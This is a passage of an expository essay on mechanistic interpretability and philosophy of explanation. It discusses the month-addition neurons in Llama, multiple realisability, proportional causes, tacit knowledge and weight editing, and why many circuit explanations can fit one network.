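At the level of weights, Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Each neuron has three lists of weights, *g*, *u* and *d*. If *h* is the activation vector that reaches the MLP, the neuron adds

SiLU(*g*·*h*) × (*u*·*h*) × *d*

to the vector at that position. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first two factors are single numbers that determine how strongly the neuron responds, and *d* determines the direction in which it changes the activations.

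In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one of the lists *g* and *u* reads the starting month, day or hour, the other reads the interval, and the neuron multiplies the results. Rotating a circle requires such products, which appear in the formulas for cos(θ + φ) and sin(θ + φ). Each neuron writes to a circle with a particular period, and the contributions of several neurons add up to the right position on it.

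Switching off all 28 neurons reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Switching off the two neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers, which for "five months after November" would be March and May.

These predictions are more specific than any we could get from the task or the algorithm. But the 28 neurons also help calculate with weekdays, hours and plain numbers, so editing them to change how the model handles months will probably affect those calculations too. Their weights also don't explain how a sum of 16 becomes "April", because that happens in later layers. And if we didn't already know which features the neurons read and write, it would be hard to tell from their weights that they perform addition.

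### Training the features

Features can also be a target for training. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,074 questions about intervals of up to 95 months, and the model got 36.3% right. Training a small set of extra weights on the correct answers raised this to 71.9%. Another set was trained without the answers, by rewarding the model only for placing the starting month and the interval closer to their ideal positions on the decimal circles in layer 18. With these weights, accuracy was 73.3%. Both kinds of training used only questions in which the starting month and the interval added up to 24 or less.

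This is strong evidence that the features matter, because the researchers improved the model's answers by specifying what its activations should look like. But blurred circles alone don't explain why the original model was wrong. When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved positions into it, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training the circles must therefore have changed something else that improved the answers, which the explanation in terms of circles leaves out.

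The origin of the decimal circles is another open question. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of twelve months from word statistics, but their theory doesn't cover the neurons that add. The decimal circles presumably arise partly because text contains many decimal numbers, but nobody in these studies worked out how training on such text produces these particular neurons.

### Knowing the order of the months

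"It knows the order of the months" explains why a model answers "April" when asked which month is five months after November, without citing anything inside the model. People would explain one another's answers the same way. This explanation also predicts success on many questions that don't involve addition, such as which month comes between June and August, regardless of their exact wording. It also suggests a way to change the answer without access to the weights. If a prompt says that a king has abolished January, a model that understands this and knows the order of the months should say that five months after November is May.

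We can test these predictions only by asking the model questions. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) defend such experiments as a kind of behavioural science, and one of their examples shows how a prediction can fail when it is based on what a model seems to know. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z as the months return to January after December. GPT-4 could decode messages in such a cipher but had trouble encoding them. If we had explained its success at decoding by saying that it knew how the cipher worked, we would have expected it to encode messages too. A similar test for months would be to ask which month comes four months *before* July, a question that Feucht and colleagues left out of their study.

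The question about October is harder to explain this way. The model may well be able to say that June is the sixth month, and its activations often contain the correct sum even when it names the wrong month. If a person did this, we would call it a slip, and we don't usually explain slips by the person's beliefs. Dennett advised switching to the design stance when a system doesn't behave rationally. Here that would mean finding out how the model gets from 30 to June, which is the part of the calculation that nobody has yet explained.

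## Whether weights are the right level of explanation

A language model's weights and prompt determine the probabilities it computes. One could conclude that the weights are the real explanation of what the model does, and that descriptions in terms of circles, sums and knowledge of the calendar are shorthand for people who can't follow billions of numbers. Philosophers have argued about the equivalent claim for brains since the 1960s, and most of their arguments also apply to networks.

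### Reordering the units

A small network can compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It needs only two hidden units between the inputs and the output. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

*p* = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

*q* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

output = *p* − 2*q*

If one input is 1, then *p* is 1, *q* is 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, then *p* is 2, *q* is 1 and the output is 0.

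Now suppose we swap the two units and move their connections with them. The weights at each position change, but the output is still −2*q* + *p* for every input. Four hidden units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 24 settings of the weights that compute the same function. One MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and the number of possible orders has more than 50,000 digits. We can also double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the function. Any other positive factor works too, so there are infinitely many more settings.

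The argument from *multiple realisability* starts from such facts. Networks with different weights can have the same concept. An explanation of the concept should cite something that all of them share, but they share no particular weights, so particular weights don't explain it. Hilary Putnam argued similarly in the 1960s that pain can't be one particular brain state, because an octopus can presumably be in pain too, and its nervous system is very different from ours.

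Reordering the units supports this argument less than it seems to, because it only rules out explanations that depend on where a weight is stored. Someone explaining XOR by citing weights can say that some unit computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) and that the output subtracts twice its value, which is true in either order.

A different network for the same task is a better example:

*r* = ReLU(*a* − *b*)

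*s* = ReLU(*b* − *a*)

output = *r* + *s*

No reordering or rescaling turns the first network into this one. The first adds the inputs and corrects the sum when both are 1, while this one measures how far apart they are. Piantadosi and Hill describe a more extreme possibility, *Church encoding*, in which the parts of one system interact in the same way as those of another. For example, TRUE can be a procedure that returns the first of two inputs, and FALSE one that returns the second. To compute "P and Q", we apply P to Q and FALSE. If P is TRUE, the result is Q, and if P is FALSE, the result is FALSE. These procedures behave like logical values, although they look nothing like the ones and zeros in a computer.

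In 1992 Jaegwon Kim used multiple realisability as an objection. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so tests on a hundred pieces of jadeite don't show how nephrite will behave. Similarly, if two systems with the same concept had nothing in common inside, we couldn't expect what we learned about one to hold for the other. Kim concluded that we should explain each kind of system separately. The XOR networks support his conclusion. If both inputs are 0.5, the first outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, which nobody could have predicted from the fact that both compute XOR.

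Kim's objection is strongest if the systems differ at every level below the concept, but trained language models may not. The months formed a circle in both simple word vectors and Gemma, which have very different weights, and an explanation can cite that shared circle. So multiple realisability is a good reason not to explain a concept in general by one model's weights, but a much weaker reason not to explain a particular model by its own weights.

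### Pegs, pigeons and boiling water

Putnam's 1975 example of a peg and a board applies even to a single system. The board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch high goes through the square hole but not the round one. Whether the peg fits depends only on the shapes and sizes of the peg and the holes, and on the peg and the board being rigid. Putnam thought that deducing the result from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board would be either a terrible explanation or no explanation at all, because it would bury these facts among irrelevant ones.

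Stephen Yablo made the idea more exact in 1992. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. "It was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, because she would have pecked at crimson too, and "it was coloured" is too general, because she wouldn't have pecked at blue. "It was red" is *proportional* to the effect, meaning that it includes enough to account for the pecking and no unnecessary detail.

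A full list of Llama's weights contains a lot of detail that makes no difference to most of its answers. Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory, and most of its answers stay the same. Millière and Buckner say that even a complete mathematical description of a language model, as one enormous function, would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a specific context. A reader with unlimited memory would still have to work out which weights mattered, so the limits of human memory are not the only problem.

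Which details matter to an explanation depends on the question. If we ask why Llama answered "April" to one question about months and "June" to another, its weights can't explain the difference, because they were the same both times while the prompts and activations differed. If we ask why Llama usually gets such questions right and GPT-2 doesn't, a pattern in the weights is a good candidate. Proportionality doesn't always favour the higher level, since "it knows the order of the months" is too general to explain why Llama gave the wrong answer when asked about twenty months after October.

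Yablo's condition also needs some limit on what counts as a cause. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles her. Then "she saw something red or someone tickled her" fits the condition better than "she saw something red", because she might still have pecked without the red thing, but hardly anyone would prefer that explanation. The same problem arises for a neuron that responds to both months and French cooking. "Months or French cooking" may describe the neuron accurately, but it is a poor explanation of why the model answered "April".

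Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit explained in 1990 how a higher-level cause can be informative even if lower-level causes produce the entire effect. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass at a weak point, but if it had missed, another would have cracked the glass soon afterwards. The temperature made it almost certain that one of them would. Jackson and Pettit call this a *program explanation*, because the temperature ensures that something will bring about the effect, much as a computer program ensures that some electrical event will. In the same way, knowing that a model has DOG could let us predict that it will infer "Rex is an animal" from "Rex is a dog" however we word the question, even if different neurons produce the inference each time.

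Physics backs up the claim about the flask. Having a concept doesn't give us the same guarantee, as shown by the models that defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to produce one. A program explanation that cites a concept therefore needs evidence that the model would have succeeded in other circumstances, which can come from testing the model in many circumstances or from studying the mechanism.

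### The same weights on another planet

If what a concept is about depends on a corpus or a community, the weights alone can't determine which concept it is. If people on Twin Earth wrote exactly the same text as we did and trained the same network from the same starting values, they would get the same weights, but their model's word "water" would refer to XYZ instead of H₂O.

The argument assumes that a concept's identity depends partly on what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill, however, hold that the relations among a system's internal states matter most. A model's weights determine its activations for every possible input, so they also determine those relations. On this view, the weights would determine most of a concept's content, although nobody could identify that content from the weights without studying the activations.

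Even if reference is essential, the weights may still determine how the concept works. Donald Davidson pointed out that a skin condition counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. A lamp could leave skin in exactly the same state, so a doctor who examined only the skin couldn't tell whether it was sunburn, but could explain why it hurt. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state, from its *content*, which is what the state represents. It criticizes researchers for using "feature" to mean both. Studying weights and activations can tell us about the vehicle, and everything we find that way would be equally true of the model on Twin Earth.

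We do need facts from outside the model to explain why its answers are good. If asked whether it is safe to drink from a river, both models might say to boil the water first. The weights explain why they give this advice, but whether the advice keeps anyone healthy depends on what boiling does to the liquid in the river, and boiling might affect XYZ quite differently from H2O.

### What right answers can't settle

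The arguments so far give reasons to explain a model at a higher level than its weights. They don't show that we can ignore the inside of the model, because very different mechanisms can produce the same right answers. The two XOR networks agree on all four combinations of ones and zeros, and Block's lookup table could pass any conversation test of limited length.

Real models raise the same problem. Millière and Buckner discuss tests of whether someone understands that other people can have false beliefs. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on the classic versions. Models did much worse when another researcher made small changes to the questions that still required reasoning about a false belief. The original questions were almost certainly in GPT-3's training data, so its good score was weak evidence that it had the concept BELIEF.

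But in this case, more behavioural testing exposed the problem. Holtzman and Tan say that if we discovered intelligent aliens, playing card games with them would teach us many things that would be hard to learn by dissection. Williams and colleagues also reject a sharp contrast between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms, since odd errors can suggest what mechanism to look for. For instance, if we give the XOR networks two inputs of 0.5, their outputs show that they work differently. Still, someone had to think of trying 0.5, and no finite set of tests rules out every imitation.

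### One fact, many questions

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes a test that depends on a model's internal structure. She adapts Martin Davies's 1990 account of *tacit knowledge*, which lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program has explicit knowledge if, for example, it stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up when someone asks. A network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs can conform to the rule "pointy ears mean cat" without knowing it. If all the cats in the photographs also have slitted pupils, the network conforms equally well to "slitted pupils mean cat". Quine raised this problem in 1970 for the idea that speakers tacitly know a grammar, since many sets of rules can fit the same behaviour.

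Davies holds that tacit knowledge requires a *causal common factor*. A network that completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris" could have memorised each sentence separately, or the same part of the network could produce both answers. The network tacitly knows where the tower is only in the second case. We can test which case holds by intervening on the network, since changing a shared part should change all the answers about the tower together, while changing how the network completes one memorised sentence should leave the others the same.

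Davies himself thought that networks like these couldn't have tacit knowledge. He required all inputs about one subject to have an identical property that sends them to the same mechanism, but a network's pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns are enough. In a language model, inputs with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, so a single mechanism can handle them.

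Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed weights in GPT-J, an early language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. They altered one table of weights, *W*, in an MLP. In simplified form, the edited table does this to a vector *k* that reaches it:

*W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*b*·*k*)*v*

Meng and colleagues chose *b* so that *b*·*k* is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and close to 0 for other subjects, and chose *v* so that adding it produces the new city. The edited model also gave the new location when they reworded the question, and most of its answers about other things stayed the same. Budding considers this good but preliminary evidence of a common factor. Because the edit changed weights across a whole table, it is not evidence that any single weight held the fact.

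Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. An edit could therefore change the model's answer without acting where the fact is stored. The Eiffel Tower edit also acts at the last token of the tower's name, so the reworded questions may share only a mechanism for processing the words "Eiffel Tower". A better test would describe the tower without naming it, for example as "the iron tower built for the 1889 world's fair", and check whether the edit still changed the model's answer about its location.

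Even a perfect result would not be enough to show that a model has a concept. As Budding notes, a speaker can tacitly know a rule of grammar without having the concepts needed to state it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that interpretability research should also go beyond concepts, because understanding AI systems requires knowing their *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. Finding the concepts EIFFEL TOWER and ROME active in a model wouldn't tell us whether the model believes that the tower is in Rome or is only supposing so because a user asked it to.

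The paper also distinguishes attitudes that are currently active from *dispositional* ones, which a person has even while asleep. The weights are a more natural explanation for the dispositional kind. If a user asks a model to suppose that the tower is in Rome, the activations change only for that conversation, whereas Meng's edit changed the weights and so affected every later conversation. If a model has lasting beliefs at all, the weights help explain why they last.

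### What counts as a mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not a chat system with search tools and stored instructions. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the network rather than useful fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output without gaps, and a falsifiable one could be shown to be wrong.

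The account of how Llama adds months doesn't fully meet this demanding standard, because nobody has explained how the model gets from the sum to the name of the month. Saying that the model "knows the order of the months" doesn't meet it either, because that describes no steps.

But the definition doesn't require an explanation to cite individual weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the variables in an explanation are usually features rather than weights or single neurons, and that researchers have to postulate these features and then look for them, as physicists did with subatomic particles. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define the field as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, and describe a *circuit* as a set of features linked by weights. To explain a circuit, researchers therefore still have to identify the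 features that the weights connect.

Many critics of mechanistic interpretability assume that it works from the bottom up. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare it to forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the air. They also contrast the terabytes of weights in an advanced model with the paragraph or so that a person can hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, we could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

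The argument from size works against explaining an entire model in a paragraph, but not against explaining how it adds months. The point about rare cases is a good one, but it applies to short explanations at any level, including the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, which studies and controls patterns of activity across many neurons. Those patterns are also inside the model, and many researchers would call that approach mechanistic. Williams and colleagues answer the charge of reductionism by saying that mechanisms exist at many levels. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a mechanism for memory, then explain the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell, and both accounts are mechanistic.

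Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest evidence is the field's record. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of texts. A team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and their explanation worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". That conclusion is harder to defend now that researchers have swapped France for China inside a model and changed several of its answers, though those swaps failed more often than they worked.

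### Eighty-five circuits for one task

A more serious problem for mechanistic explanation is that several incompatible accounts can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three units each, it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They removed everything outside a circuit and tested whether the circuit alone still gave the right answers. Eighty-five circuits made no errors. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

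For example, a network could run both of the earlier XOR mechanisms side by side, with each given half its usual weight, and count any output above 0.25 as 1. If we remove either mechanism, the other still gets every answer right. One researcher could therefore find a circuit that adds the inputs and corrects the sum, while another finds one that compares the inputs. Both researchers would be wrong to call their circuit *the* mechanism, because the network uses both.

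Méloux and colleagues also tried a stricter method. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match required that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons always had the same effect on the output. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. When they repeated the experiments with layers of different widths, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

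These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so there is little evidence to rule out wrong explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, which suggests that a language model's many tasks might also reduce it. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem may not occur in language models, but say that anyone who thinks it doesn't has to show why.

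Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is one ideal explanation of what a network does, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's own. That is compatible with these results, because the network carries out one definite series of multiplications even though more than one short summary of it can pass researchers' tests. The weights are the one description nobody disputes, which is an argument for explaining the network in terms of them, but they avoid the ambiguity only because they summarise nothing. A better response is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. In the network with two XOR mechanisms, neither half would then count as a complete explanation.

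### From a label to a cause

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many claims about mechanisms go further than the evidence. A probe that predicts from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a harmful request shows only an association between the activations and refusal. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have shown that the change increases refusals on the prompts they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism for refusal or that the change will work on a new kind of trick prompt.

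According to Joshi and colleagues, it is harder to support claims about what would have happened in a single case, such as the claim that a model would have refused a particular request if one of its states had been different. This seems less of a problem for networks than for people, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with the state changed, while a doctor can't go back and give a patient a different drug. But the researcher can't conclude from that one case that the same change would work for other prompts.

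Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a long list of directions, have several of these problems at once. More than one list may rebuild the activations well. Williams and colleagues describe *feature splitting*, in which the settings researchers choose determine how many features they find and how fine-grained those features are. One setting might give a single direction for dogs, while another might give separate directions for terriers and spaniels. The method also assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this as an example of how theory affects what researchers observe.

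Williams and colleagues think feature splitting looks like a failure only if we expect a single correct way of dividing up the network. That seems right for dogs and terriers, since we can count animals by species or by breed. But Joshi and colleagues also report that automatically written descriptions of features can score well even when the structure they describe is random. The argument about feature splitting doesn't address this finding, because a description that fits a random pattern doesn't give us a second correct way of dividing up the network, and its high score is a sign that the score doesn't measure what people hoped.

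Some distinctions may also be impossible to recover from the available data. If every complaint in a set of reviews is about hotels and all the praise is about restaurants, no analysis of those reviews alone can show whether a direction stands for complaints or for hotels. To tell the two apart, researchers need other examples, such as a complaint about a restaurant. So when people say they have found a model's concept, we should ask which alternatives their examples could have ruled out.

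### What pluralism rules out

Williams and colleagues defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that the precision an explanation needs depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who wants to make a model slightly more cheerful may need only one direction in its activations, but guaranteeing that it will never give instructions for making a poison requires far more detail.

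Pluralism rules out the claim that weights are the only real explanation, and the version of the redescription fallacy that says a model has no concepts because it only multiplies numbers. It also rules out dismissing weights altogether, because we need to cite them to explain why a change to a model lasts.

An explanation can be wrong even at its own level. Méloux and colleagues compared explanations that had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, so a difference in level can't reconcile them. If two such explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong, but if they predict the same results for every possible intervention, the choice between them may not matter much. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, by Lagrange and Hamilton, which describe different underlying quantities but make the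 same predictions.

Explanations at different levels can also conflict. Suppose one researcher says that a model answers questions about dogs correctly because it has the concept DOG, and another finds that it uses ten thousand unconnected mechanisms, one for each question. On the representational view, the finding refutes the explanation, because the model has no reusable state for dogs. Someone who thinks that having a concept depends on the best interpretation of behaviour can keep the explanation, as long as the model also does well on new questions. So a pluralist who says that both researchers are right has already taken a side on what it is to have a concept.
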